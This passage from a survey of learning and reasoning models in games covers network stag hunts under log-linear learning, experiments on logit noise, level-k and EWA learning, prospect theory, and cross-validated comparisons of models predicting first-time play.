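Wang and colleagues study log-linear learning at finite β. Each agent in a network plays a stag hunt with its neighbors and uses the same action with all of them. Each link uses the version of the game with task difficulty θ, in which Stag yields 1 − θ or −θ and Hare yields 0. An agent's payoff is the sum over its links.

This game has a potential function on any network in which links run both ways. If we set it to zero when everyone hunts hares, it equals the number of links between two stag hunters, minus θ for every link that each stag hunter has. When everyone hunts stag, it is therefore (1 − 2θ) times the number of links. The potential is highest when everyone hunts stag if θ is below 1/2, and when everyone hunts hares if θ is above 1/2.

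Wang and colleagues prove that the long-run probability of everyone choosing the risk-dominant action rises with β and whenever a link is added between two unlinked agents. With θ = 0.3, a new link adds 0.4 to the potential of every combination of actions in which both newly linked agents hunt stag, including all-Stag. It adds nothing if both hunt hares and subtracts 0.3 if they differ. No combination gains more than all-Stag and some gain less, so all-Stag becomes more likely.

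They also ask how precise agents must be to coordinate with a given probability. In a K-regular network, where every agent has K links, they prove that a β of

(1 / (|½ − θ| · K)) · (log(p)/N − log(1 − p^(1/N)))

is always enough for N agents to coordinate perfectly with probability p. For 14 agents, θ = 0.3 and p = 0.9, the second factor is 4.886. Dividing it by 0.2K gives 24.4/K.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the minimum β is inversely proportional to K. But their result is only an upper bound on the minimum, so the true minimum could fall faster than 1/K.

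A simple lower bound on β closes most of the gap. Starting from all-Stag, one agent's switch to Hare lowers the potential by 0.7K, and 14 combinations of actions differ from all-Stag by one such switch. All other combinations can only reduce the probability of all-Stag further, so that probability is at most 1/(1 + 14 · exp(−0.7Kβ)). For it to reach 90%, β must be at least 6.9/K.

| Links per agent | Lower bound | Actual minimum β | Upper bound |
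|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a circle) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 12.2 |
| 13 (everyone linked) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 1.9 |

The minimum is therefore close to 7/K in both cases, and the published bound is more than three times too high.

Extra links help almost entirely because each agent's payoffs are summed across its links. An agent with 13 neighbors has 6.5 times as much at stake in each choice as an agent with two, which has the same effect as a higher β. If agents earned the average over their links instead of the sum, the required β would be about 7.3 on the circle and 7.0 with everyone linked.

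### Which networks coordinate best?

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of links and a small enough β, the best network is regular, or as close to regular as the numbers allow. The potential of all-Stag depends only on the total number of links, so the best network is the one that gives the least combined weight to all the alternatives. At small β, this weight grows with the sum of the squares of the agents' link counts, which is smallest when every agent has the same number of links.

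At moderate β, they prove only that regular networks maximize a lower bound on the probability of coordination. When they calculated the actual probability for networks with 14 agents and 42 links, it was higher for the regular network than for the random irregular networks they compared it with. They leave open whether this always holds.

Third, they argue that among very large networks, regular ones are best at every β. The argument treats the potential of a randomly chosen combination of actions as normally distributed. This approximation describes typical combinations, in which about half the agents hunt stag, but at higher β most of the weight is on rare combinations in which nearly all do. With θ = 0.3, six links per agent and β = 1, the approximation gives all-Stag a probability greater than 1, however large the network is. The result is therefore convincing only when β is low.

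Experiments with people give mixed evidence on whether network structure affects where play settles. Zhang and Bolton (2012), in *Social Network Effects on Coordination*, found that people in denser networks coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium more than people in sparser ones did. In *Coordination on Networks*, people played a stag hunt on either a random network or a tightly clustered one. The structure did not affect where they converged, although simulated best responders had behaved very differently on the two networks.

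Frey, Corten and Buskens, in *Equilibrium selection in network coordination games*, also found that network structure did not affect how often inexperienced groups reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Experienced players coordinated on it even though it was not risk dominant. Players' reactions to departures from an established equilibrium also cast doubt on the idea that noise pushes groups toward the risk-dominant equilibrium.

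### Do people make logit mistakes?

The long-run prediction depends on the kind of mistake players make, so experimenters have studied the mistakes directly. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, found that 96% of choices in a network experiment were best responses to what neighbors had just done. Deviations were less frequent when they meant giving up a larger payoff, as the logit rule predicts. But the deviation rate also varied between people and with their recent payoffs, in ways that suggest trial and error, and a single fixed β captures neither pattern.

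*Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020) appears to describe the same experiment. Twenty people sat on a virtual circle, each linked to four others, and chose red or blue for 150 rounds. Players earned one unit for every neighbor who chose the same color, plus a bonus for choosing their personal favorite. Half of the players favored red and half favored blue. In one network, two of each player's neighbors shared the player's favorite.

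Everyone choosing their own favorite color is an equilibrium whether the bonus is 1 or 3, so players who start there and never err will stay there. The game has a potential function, equal to the number of matching links plus the total of all bonuses. With a bonus of 1, the potential is 40 when everyone chooses their favorite and 50 when everyone chooses the same color. With a bonus of 3, these values are 80 and 70. Noisy players should settle on the outcome with the higher potential, so they should converge on one color in the first case and keep to their favorites in the second.

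This happened in all six groups, three with each bonus. The players revised simultaneously, so the Gibbs formula does not apply exactly, but it gives the right direction. The mistakes also fit a logit curve with β = 1.5. At this precision, players make a mistake that lowers their payoff by one unit 18% of the time, and one that lowers it by three units 1% of the time. With a bonus of 1, a player who leaves their favorite color loses only one unit at first, and two such mistakes can turn the whole circle to one color. Although only 4% of choices were mistakes, a model without them would have predicted the wrong outcome for half the groups.

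Lim and Neary reached a less favorable conclusion about logit. They had 240 students in Hong Kong play three versions of their game, in groups of 20, for 200 rounds. After each round, players learned their own payoff and how many people had chosen each action. More than 92% of choices were best responses to the previous round.

The logit rule implies that players make mistakes less often as the best response pays more, and more often as the other action pays more. None of the 12 sessions clearly showed both effects. In the pooled data, players made mistakes less often when the best response paid more, but the other action's payoff had no clear effect. When Lim and Neary analyzed the three versions separately, the effect of the best response's payoff was clear in only one.

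The game is not ideal for separating these effects. Each additional player who chooses a raises the payoff from a and lowers the payoff from b by fixed amounts, so for players in one group with the same best response, either payoff determines the other. The analysis can separate the effects only by comparing groups or situations in which people also have different reasons to deviate, so it is weak evidence that people ignore what a mistake would earn them.

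Other patterns are harder to reconcile with logit. Mistakes became less frequent over the 200 rounds, while a fixed β implies a constant rate for the same payoffs. People who deviated in one round deviated again in the next about half the time, compared with 3% to 4% of the time after a best response. Some of this may come from differences between people, since someone careless in one round will probably be careless in the next. But in surveys afterwards, some players said they had deviated on purpose to show others they were unhappy with the current outcome.

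Players also deviated more often when the group was coordinating on the action they liked less. When a was the best response for everyone, players who preferred b deviated in 18% to 35% of their choices, compared with 1% to 7% for players who preferred a. Lim and Neary interpret this as evidence of directed mistakes. But logit predicts a difference in the same direction, because under logit players are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more points. In the version with a majority of 15, a minority player loses 20 points by leaving all-a, while a majority player loses 58.

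The two experiments disagree about whether deviations persist. Mäs and Nax found little sign that they cluster in time. Persistence affects how quickly a group can change equilibrium, because leaving one usually takes several deviations close together. Such clusters are much more common when the same people keep deviating for several rounds than when mistakes are independent and occur at the same average rate. In Lim and Neary's sessions, the group's best responses shifted toward a different equilibrium between 5 and 27 times in 200 rounds.

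## How do limited reasoners and prospect-theory players learn?

In the basic level-k model, a level-1 player expects opponents to choose at random and never revises that belief, even when their play contradicts it. This does little harm in a model of first encounters but makes no sense in repeated play. One remedy is to let players revise their guesses about how many steps of reasoning others take. Another is to have them track each action's payoff without reasoning about what causes it.

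### Revising a guess about other people's levels

*A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games* (Ho and Su, 2013) takes the first approach. Its main example is the centipede game, in which players take turns choosing whether to take a pot of money or pass. An earlier version, *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games* (2010), describes a game with four stages. The pot starts at $5 and doubles after every pass, and whoever takes it gets 80%. At the last stage, taking pays the second player $32 and passing pays $16, so the second player should take. Knowing this, the first player should take at the third stage. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the first player should take immediately.

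In the model, level-0 players always pass. Level-1 players take only at the last stage, and each further level starts taking one stage earlier. Unlike in the basic model, players can reason as far as they like, but they stop at a low level because they doubt that others go further. Each player starts certain of the opponent's level, and this initial belief counts as much as b rounds of experience. After each round, the player adds one to the count for the level the opponent seemed to use, then chooses whichever level does best against the levels counted so far.

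The payoffs determine how fast players move up. Taking now gives a player 80% of the current pot. Passing gives 40% of it if the opponent takes next, and 320% if the opponent passes too, so taking is better only if the probability that the opponent takes next is above 6/7. A level-1 player starts out certain that opponents always pass, but nobody in the model does. After t rounds, the player thinks the opponent will take with probability t/(t + b), and moves up to level 2 when this exceeds 6/7, which happens once t is greater than 6b. The next move takes another 42b rounds, because new evidence must now outweigh 7b rounds' worth of evidence for lower levels. Everyone ends up taking immediately, but each step takes seven times as long as the one before. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Ho and Su also analyze, the corresponding probability is 1/2, so each step takes only twice as long.

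Ho and Su fitted the model to centipede games that McKelvey and Palfrey had run with students from Caltech and Pasadena Community College. Each student played nine or ten times. For the Caltech students, the estimate of b was 0.25, so level-1 players should move up after two rounds. Letting players revise their beliefs improved the fit, raising the log-likelihood from −312.3 to −305.8. For the community college students, b was 1.67, which is too high for anyone to move up within ten rounds, so the dynamic model makes the same predictions as one with fixed levels. Both versions fit far better than backward induction in both groups, but most of the improvement comes from the levels and very little from the learning.

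Rampal (2022) used a race game to test a model in which players look a limited number of moves ahead and are unsure how far their opponents look. Some experienced players gave up a sure win to try for a larger payoff, which they could get only if the opponent made a mistake. The model explained the data better than dynamic level-k or a version of quantal response equilibrium (QRE).

In the stag hunt, revising levels has no effect because every level above 0 chooses the same action. *A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games* avoids this problem with a model in which level-0 players adjust their actions to the results of earlier rounds, while higher-level players update their beliefs about others' levels. If level-0 hunters start hunting hares after a few failed stag hunts, the higher levels have a reason to switch too.

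### Keeping score of each action

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, describe players who need no theory of their opponents. Experience-weighted attraction (EWA) gives each action j a score, called its attraction, which changes after every round t:

N(t) = ρ · N(t−1) + 1

Aⱼ(t) = (φ · N(t−1) · Aⱼ(t−1) + dⱼ · πⱼ(t)) / N(t)

Here πⱼ(t) is the payoff that action j earned, or would have earned, against what the other players did in that round. The weight dⱼ is 1 for the action the player chose and δ for every other action. N(t) measures experience, and φ and ρ set how quickly old attractions and old experience fade. Players then choose by a rule such as logit, with attractions in place of expected payoffs.

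Suppose a hunter catches a hare while the partner waits for a stag. Hare gets credit for the 1 it earned, and Stag gets credit for 5δ, a fraction of the 5 it would have earned. If δ is above 0.2, Stag gets more credit than Hare. If δ is zero, the hunter learns nothing about Stag from this round.

Several familiar models are special cases of EWA:

| δ | φ and ρ | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
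| 0 | ρ = 0 | Repeats actions that have paid well (reinforcement) |
| 1 | Both 1 | Responds to the frequencies of others' past actions (fictitious play) |
| 1 | Both 0 | Responds to others' latest actions, as in log-linear learning |

In the second row, an action's attraction is its average payoff against everything the opponents have done, which is also its expected payoff if they keep choosing each of their actions as often as before. So a player can act exactly like someone with beliefs about opponents just by tracking these averages.

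Camerer and Ho's estimates of δ were generally about 0.5, so people seem to give the payoffs they missed about half the weight of those they received. Estimates of φ were mostly between 0.8 and 1, and those of ρ ranged from zero up to φ. EWA usually fitted better than its special cases, though belief-based models did better in some constant-sum games. According to the 1997 working paper, reinforcement models often fitted the estimation data better than belief-based models but predicted new data less well.

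The difference between φ and ρ affects how often people make mistakes. If both are 0.9, attractions are weighted averages of payoffs. If φ is 0.9 and ρ is zero, they are running totals, which can grow to ten times the average payoff. Larger attractions have the same effect as higher precision, so mistakes become rarer with experience. This could explain why Lim and Neary's players made fewer mistakes over time.

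With so many parameters, however, EWA can fit many kinds of behavior. In *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games*, Ho, Camerer and Chong respond to this criticism with a version that has only one free parameter. They fix some of the others and calculate the rest from the player's experience.

*A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports that when EWA learners change their strategies quickly, coordination games have several stable resting points that correspond to the Nash equilibria. Two stag hunters who learn this way may therefore end up at either equilibrium, depending on where they start. In games like matching pennies, the same kind of learning commonly leads to cycles or chaos.

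### What if some players know that others are learning?

An EWA player does not consider how a current choice will affect what the partner does later. In *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2000) add sophisticated players who take this effect into account. These players know that some of the others learn by EWA, forecast what those learners will do and respond to the forecast. Some are farsighted enough to accept a loss now to teach the others.

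Suppose a hunter has chosen Hare in all four rounds so far, and the partner best responds to the frequencies of the hunter's past actions. A sophisticated but shortsighted hunter expects the partner to choose Hare next and chooses Hare too. A farsighted one can hunt stag alone for three rounds, earning 2 less each time than by choosing Hare. The partner has then seen Stag in three rounds out of seven, which is above the belief threshold of 1/3, and switches to Stag. From then on the hunter earns 5 per round instead of 1, so teaching is worthwhile if at least five rounds remain. Teaching makes much less sense if partners change every round, because most of the benefit then goes to other people. Camerer and colleagues found that the extended model predicted behavior in guessing games and repeated trust games better than EWA alone.

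*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that people anticipate their influence on others. In an inspection game, 67 people played 150 rounds as an employee who could work or shirk, against an employer who could inspect or not. They believed the employer was a person, but it was an algorithm. In the best-fitting model, players track the employer's past choices and also expect their own choices to change what the employer does. This model fit better than both reinforcement learning and fictitious play. Its advantage over a mixed strategy with no learning was a little more than twice the standard error, so the evidence is not overwhelming.

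Sohail and colleagues also fitted these models to the choices of language models. In repeated rock-paper-scissors against algorithms at levels 0, 1 and 2, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher than people did, and its choices were consistent with deeper reasoning when its opponent was more sophisticated.

The rock-paper-scissors task comes from *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, in which Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues developed a model called CHASE for it. In this game, it helps to think further than the opponent, but only if it is by the right amount. If Ann has often played rock lately, a level-1 opponent will play paper, so Ann should play scissors. If the opponent has not noticed her habit, scissors may be a poor choice.

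A player in the CHASE model therefore tries to infer the opponent's level from recent moves. *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions* describes a version with three levels. Level 0 repeats its own most frequent recent actions, level 1 plays whatever best counters the other player's recent actions, and level 2 best responds to level 1. The player updates its beliefs about the opponent's level by Bayes' rule, gradually giving older evidence less weight. For example, suppose all three levels seem equally likely at first, and the opponent makes a move with a 60% probability at level 1 and 20% at each of the others. The probability that the opponent is at level 1 then rises from 33% to 60%.

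CHASE also includes noisy choice and loss aversion, so it combines elements of all three families of models. Loss aversion can affect choices in rock-paper-scissors only because ties are possible. A player who especially dislikes losing may accept a lower chance of winning for a higher chance of a tie.

### Levels of reasoning about whole strategies

Models that apply levels of reasoning to one round at a time are of little use in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Defecting always gives a higher payoff within a single round, so every level above 0 defects. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, instead define levels over strategies for the whole repeated game.

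In one experiment, 394 students at Purdue University played 25 repeated games, each with a randomly chosen partner. In each round, the players earned 25 each if both defected, and 32, 40 or 48 each if both cooperated, depending on the treatment. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other 12. After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing.

Before each game, students picked one of ten strategies, and the computer played it for them. One was to always defect. Another, called grim, was to cooperate until the other player defected and then defect for the rest of the game. In the first and last games, students also estimated what share of the others had chosen each strategy, and accurate estimates earned more money. These estimates help distinguish players at different levels who choose the same strategy. For example, someone might always defect because they expect opponents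 to choose at random, or because they expect everyone else to defect.

Level-0 players pick one of the ten strategies at random. Level-1 players therefore think each strategy has a 10% chance of being chosen, and best respond. Level-2 players expect only strategies that a level-1 player might choose. Gill and Rosokha allowed for some error in both beliefs and choices, measured by how much it would reduce the payoff. They set the limit on this error at the value that assigned as many students as possible to exactly one level, which was between 11% and 12% of the payoff.

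| Consistent with | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both levels | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither level | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Among students assigned to exactly one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of abstract reasoning were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. The probability of being at level 2 was also 22 percentage points higher in the last game than in the first. Both effects remained when Gill and Rosokha used other limits on error.

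Thinking further did not always make students less cooperative. Gill and Rosokha also used a broader classification that assigned the students in the "both levels" row to the level that better matched their beliefs. In the first game, when mutual cooperation paid 32, 84% of level-2 students chose to always defect. When it paid 48, no level-2 student chose a strategy that starts by defecting.

The shift toward level 2 may not reflect deeper reasoning. After 24 games, students had seen many of their opponents' choices. If many opponents play as level-1 players would, a student who remembers this will have level-2 beliefs. Level 2 is also a broader category, because it allows any mixture of the strategies that level-1 players might choose, while level 1 requires beliefs close to 10% for each strategy. One student assigned to level 2 was certain that everyone would always defect and did the same,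 which fits a Nash equilibrium equally well. The link with test scores in the first game is harder to explain by experience, but the main estimate combines both games.

### Log-linear learning with loss aversion

None of the learning models above includes all of cumulative prospect theory (CPT). Adding CPT to log-linear learning is easy in the original stag hunt, because a hunter revising their action can see the partner's current action. There are no probabilities to distort, so only the value function matters.

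With the 1992 parameters, payoffs of 5, 1 and −1 are worth 4.12, 1 and −2.25 to a hunter. Switching to Stag therefore lowers a hunter's value by 3.25 if the partner is hunting hares and raises it by 3.12 if the partner is hunting stag. If the potential is set to zero when both hunt hares, it is −3.25 when only one hunts stag and −3.25 + 3.12, or about −0.13, when both do. For hunters who care only about average payoffs, the potential when both hunt stag is 2, so CPT moves the highest potential from both hunting stag to both hunting hares.

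| How hunters value payoffs | Potential of both Stag | Both Stag, β = 1 | Both Hare, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 2 | 85% | 12% |
| Diminishing value only | 1.12 | 71% | 23% |
| Loss aversion only | 0.75 | 66% | 31% |
| Both | −0.13 | 45% | 51% |

Loss aversion is not enough to favor Hare without diminishing value, which makes the stag worth less than five hares. Even together they favor Hare only slightly, and at β = 10 the hunters still spend 22% of their time hunting stags together. If we add 1 to every payoff so that nobody can lose, the potential of both hunting stag rises to 1.16 and Stag is favored again. Nick Feltovich, Atsushi Iwasaki and Sobei Oda found that the effects of adding a constant grow over time, which fits this account because the hunters' values affect every revision.

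The starting point may matter more than the long-run shares. At β = 3, loss-averse hunters who start by hunting hares take about 34,000 steps on average before both hunt stag, and the opposite change takes about 23,000. For hunters who value payoffs in proportion to their size, the change from hare to stag takes about 810 steps and the change from stag to hare about 326,000. CPT therefore makes stag hunting less stable and hare hunting much harder to escape, but over a few dozen rounds both kinds of hunter will usually stay where they began.

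This calculation doesn't always extend to networks. The potential function still exists if hunters apply the value function to each partner's game separately, but if they apply it to their total payoff, the potential function generally doesn't exist and the Gibbs formula fails. This happens even on a circle of four hunters, because the value of switching to Stag no longer rises by the same amount with each neighbor who plays Stag.

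### Can accurate forecasts lead away from equilibrium?

Probability weighting matters again when players forecast what others will do. A player's forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted. For example, when the player gives Stag a 30% chance, the partner chooses Stag in about 30% of those rounds. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1997 that if expected-utility players make calibrated forecasts and best respond to them, the long-run frequencies of their combined actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, where nobody has a reason to disobey a mediator's recommendations.

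Phade and Anantharam (2018), in *Learning in Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Preferences*, show that this can fail for CPT players. In their example, the row player can take a safe 1.99 or choose a risky action whose payoff depends on which of four actions the other player takes:

| | I | II | III | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 4.60 | 3.30 | 0 | 1 |
| Safe | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

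The other player cycles through I, II, III and IV. The row player doesn't recognize the full cycle, but expects I or III with equal probability in odd rounds and II or IV with equal probability in even rounds. These forecasts are calibrated. With the probability weights in the example, Risky is worth 2.00 in every round, so the row player always chooses it.

Suppose a mediator tries to reproduce the same long-run frequencies by advising the row player to choose Risky. Knowing only this, the row player thinks that all four columns are equally likely. The row player then values Risky at just 1.985, prefers Safe and ignores the advice. The frequencies that calibrated play produced are therefore not a CPT correlated equilibrium. An expected-utility player would follow the advice, because an action that is best under two forecasts is also best under any average of them. In the full example, Phade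 and Anantharam add a third player so that the players who cycle are also best responding to calibrated forecasts.

Phade and Anantharam solve the problem by letting the mediator send any private signal, not just a recommended action. If the mediator also tells the row player whether the round is odd or even, the row player's original forecasts are restored and the row player is willing to choose Risky. They call the resulting distribution a mediated CPT correlated equilibrium, and prove that calibrated CPT players always approach the set of these equilibria. Under expected utility, the extra signals would add no new outcomes. With CPT players, someone who sees only how often each action is played could wrongly conclude that people are not best responding, because that data leaves out what each person knew when choosing.

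The two sets of equilibria are the same in any game with two players and two actions each, so this complication doesn't arise in the stag hunt. In larger games, CPT can also be a problem for players who learn from regret. A player has no regret if, looking back at all the rounds where they chose a given action, they would not have preferred a different one. Expected-utility players have strategies that guarantee this in the long run, whatever their opponents do, but Phade and Anantharam give a game in which a CPT player has no such strategy.

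## Which model best predicts first-time play?

Researchers can often find a value of τ or λ that brings a model's predictions close to the data they already have. A harder test is to estimate these values from some games and then predict play in others. Three large studies have done this for people who play each game once, without feedback between games.

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared the most published models. They pooled ten experiments, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. About three-quarters of the games gave each player three actions. They tested Nash equilibrium, quantal response equilibrium (QRE), level-k and Poisson cognitive hierarchy. They also tested noisy introspection and Stahl and Wilson's quantal level-k, which both combine noise with step-by-step reasoning. In noisy introspection, players think about what others will do, what others expect them to do, and so on,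 with more noise at each further step.

### Scoring predictions for unseen games

Wright and Leyton-Brown divided the games at random into ten parts. They estimated each model's parameters from nine parts and predicted the choices in the tenth, using each part once as the test. They repeated this procedure nine more times with new divisions. This method, called cross-validation, guards against overfitting, where a flexible model fits chance patterns that do not recur in other data. Overfitting was a problem even though no model had more than ten parameters. One version with eight parameters had the fifth-best fit to the games used for estimation but only the 14th-best predictions for new ones.

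A model's score is its likelihood, the probability it assigns to all the choices people made. Suppose ten people play the stag hunt and seven choose Stag. A model that predicts 70% Stag has a likelihood of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or 0.0022. Random guessing has a likelihood of 0.5¹⁰, or 0.0010, so the model's likelihood is 2.3 times as high. The cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5 predicts 89% Stag, which gives a likelihood of 0.0006. It correctly predicts that Stag is the more common choice, but it scores worse than random guessing because 89% is too far above the observed 70%.

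By this measure, a Nash equilibrium in which everyone chooses Stag scores zero, because it gives zero probability to Hare, which three people chose. The same problem arises for every Nash equilibrium in 82% of the games, where at least one person chose an action that no equilibrium uses. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore let Nash players choose at random with some probability, which they estimated from the data. The best estimate was well over one half, so most of the model's prediction was random choice. Even with this change, the model predicted worse than every behavioral model in eight of the ten datasets.

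### Noise and limited reasoning together

The noise-based models, QRE and noisy introspection, predicted better than the limited-reasoning models, level-k and cognitive hierarchy, in some experiments and worse in others. On the pooled data, the limited-reasoning models predicted better. Wright and Leyton-Brown took this as a sign that noise and limited reasoning are separate features of behavior. If so, a model with both should predict better than a model with either one. Quantal level-k, which has both, was the best or close to the best model in most of the experiments and clearly the best on the pooled data.

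Quantal level-k has three types of player:

- Level 0 chooses every action with equal probability.
- Level 1 responds to level 0 by the logit rule, with precision λ₁.
- Level 2 responds by the logit rule, with precision λ₂, to what it expects from level 1. It knows that level-1 players are noisy but may have the wrong idea of their precision.

The model has five parameters: the shares of players at levels 1 and 2, the two precisions, and the precision that level-2 players attribute to level-1 players.

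The estimates put 32% of players at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. With payoffs in cents, level-1 players had a precision of 0.16, but level-2 players acted as if that precision were only 0.05. If each unit of payoff in the stag hunt is worth 10 cents, Stag is 10 cents better than Hare against a random partner. Level-1 players then choose Stag 83% of the time, but level-2 players expect them to choose it only 62% of the time.

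This forecasts level-1 players poorly, but it is fairly close to the 69% of the time that levels 0 and 1 together choose Stag. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that the model was approximating a cognitive hierarchy.

### The quantal cognitive hierarchy

To find out, they tested 29 versions of the model, which differed in the number of levels, whether players respond to one lower level or to all of them, whether all levels share one precision, and whether players know how precise others are.

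Their preferred version, the Poisson quantal cognitive hierarchy, has only two parameters. The levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, and everyone above level 0 has the same precision λ. If gₖ(h) is the share that a level-k player expects at each lower level h, the strategy at level k is

sₖ = logit response, with precision λ, to the mixture Σ gₖ(h) · sₕ

As in the ordinary cognitive hierarchy model, each player has correct beliefs about the relative proportions of players at the levels below their own. Each player also has correct beliefs about how noisy those players' choices are. Camerer, Salvatore Nunnari and Palfrey had published the same model in 2016.

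The median estimates were τ = 1.12 and λ = 0.20 for each cent of payoff. In the stag hunt with 10-cent units, level 1 chooses Stag 88% of the time and level 2 99% of the time. Level-0 players bring the overall share of Stag choices down to 79%. The ordinary cognitive hierarchy with the same τ predicts 84%.

The table gives scores for some of the models on the pooled data. A score of 90 means that the test choices were 10⁹⁰ times as likely under the model as under random guessing.

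| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy | 1 | About 90 |
| Level 0 and noisy level 1 only | 2 | 87.4 |
| Quantal level-k with Poisson levels and one precision | 2 | 106.9 |
| Quantal level-k, original version | 5 | 108.7 |
| Poisson quantal cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 110.5 |
| Quantal level-k with levels 0 to 3 and free beliefs about precision | 7 | 113.5 |

The two Poisson versions with noise differ only in what players believe about others, so their scores allow a direct comparison of level-k and cognitive hierarchy beliefs. Cognitive hierarchy, in which players respond to all lower levels, predicted better. The seven-parameter model scored highest, but its score varied much more across divisions of the data. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore recommend the two-parameter quantal cognitive hierarchy model.

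The differences between the models are smaller for any one choice than these scores suggest. Each test covered roughly 1,386 choices, so a score of 110.5 means that the model gave a typical observed choice about 1.2 times the probability that guessing would. In a game with three actions, that is about 40% instead of 33%, while the ordinary cognitive hierarchy reaches about 39%. The data clearly show which model is better, but a single person's choice remains very uncertain even with that model.

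### How many steps of reasoning do people take?

Camerer and colleagues recommended τ = 1.5 for the ordinary cognitive hierarchy. They called it only a reasonable guess, but many later papers adopted it. Wright and Leyton-Brown found a much lower value, though they give two different 99% intervals for the pooled data, 0.51 to 0.59 in their introduction and 0.70 to 0.76 in their results. A τ of 1.5 implies that 22% of players choose at random, compared with 58% for a τ of 0.55 and 48% for 0.73.

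It is unlikely that half of all players choose without thinking. In the ordinary cognitive hierarchy, only level-0 players make mistakes, so every careless choice counts as level 0. When Wright and Leyton-Brown let the other levels make mistakes too, the estimate of τ rose to 1.12. The estimated number of reasoning steps therefore depends on how the model treats noise, and researchers should not use a value of τ from one model in another.

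Even with noise at every level, about a third of players remained at level 0. This is more than most earlier studies found, though close to Burchardi and Penczynski's estimate of 37%. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) define level-0 players as people who do not reason about their opponents, but note that some of the rules these players follow are quite sophisticated, such as looking for the action with the best worst-case payoff or for a fair outcome. Replacing random choice with rules like these improved predictions considerably.

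### Where does level-1 reasoning fail?

*Predicting and Understanding Initial Play* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2019) takes up a simpler task, predicting only the most common action in each of 86 symmetric games with three actions. The data came from six of the ten experiments that Wright and Leyton-Brown used, so the two studies are not independent. Picking an action at random is right a third of the time, and picking one that belongs to a pure Nash equilibrium is right 42% of the time. The level-1 action was the most common choice in 72% of the games. A cognitive hierarchy model with a fitted τ did no better, because it predicted the level-1 action in every game.

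Fudenberg and Liang then trained a decision tree, an algorithm that sorts games by a series of yes-or-no questions about their payoffs. It was right in 77% of games. They used it to find where level 1 goes wrong, by looking at the nine games that the tree predicted correctly and level 1 did not. In one of them, the row player's payoffs from two of the actions were:

| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 | Average | Share choosing it |
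|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 45 | 50 | 21 | 38.7 | 81% |
| Action 3 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 46.7 | 13% |

Action 3 is best against a random opponent, but most people chose the safer Action 1. The other eight games had the same pattern, with an action that was nearly as good on average as the level-1 action but had less variable payoffs. Fudenberg and Liang therefore made level-1 players risk averse by raising every payoff to the power α. With α = 0.625, Action 1 becomes the better choice in this game, and the model is right in 79% of all 86 games, which matches the decision tree with only one extra parameter.

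People recruited online next played 200 games with random payoffs. Level 1 did even better, predicting the most common action in 87% of these games, and the risk-averse version was right in about 90%. When online players tried the laboratory games, level 1 was right in only 68% of them, so its higher accuracy in the random games was not simply due to online players being less sophisticated than the laboratory students. Random payoffs tend to produce simpler games, often with an action that is clearly bad.

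For a tougher test, Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to recognize games where few people would choose the risk-averse level-1 action, and used it to select 200 more games. In these games, the risk-averse level-1 model was right only 38% of the time, barely better than guessing. A rule that picks the payoff-dominant Nash equilibrium, where there is one, was right 65% of the time.

One of these games resembles a stag hunt. If both players choose the first action, each gets 90, the highest payoff in the game. The second action earns slightly more on average against an opponent who chooses at random (57 rather than 55), yet 72% of players chose the first. This agrees with the stag hunt experiments that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled, in which a majority often started with Stag even though Hare was risk dominant.

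Over all 486 games, the risk-averse level-1 rule was right in 68% and the payoff-dominance rule in 56%. A combined model, which uses features of each game to choose between the two rules, was right in 79%. It switches to payoff dominance when one outcome is best for both players and the level-1 action does not lead to it.

Any ranking of models therefore depends on how the games were chosen. Laboratory games are often designed to make theories disagree, while random games are mostly easy to predict. Goeree and Holt's games are an extreme case. They picked half of them because people played close to equilibrium, and Nash equilibrium did unusually well on that half in Wright and Leyton-Brown's comparison. Fudenberg and Liang say they do not know which mix of games best represents economic life.

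### How much of behavior do the models capture?

In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by generating a far larger set of games. They recruited 4,900 people online, of whom 4,673 finished, and recorded 93,460 decisions in 2,416 two-player games with two actions per player. Each payoff table counts as two games, one for each player's role. Everyone played 20 different games, each with a new partner, and received the payoff from one of them, at most 50 cents.

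The games cover every ranking of the payoffs that gives at least one pure Nash equilibrium, which excludes games like matching pennies. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included fewer games with dominant actions (those that are best whatever the other player does) than chance would produce, but at least one player still has a dominant action in about two-thirds of the payoff tables.

To judge how good a prediction is, it helps to know how good it could be. Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the share of people choosing each action directly from the payoffs, with no theory of how people think. They then measured each model's completeness, which is how far it gets from random guessing toward the network's accuracy:

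completeness = (error of guessing − error of model) / (error of guessing − error of network)

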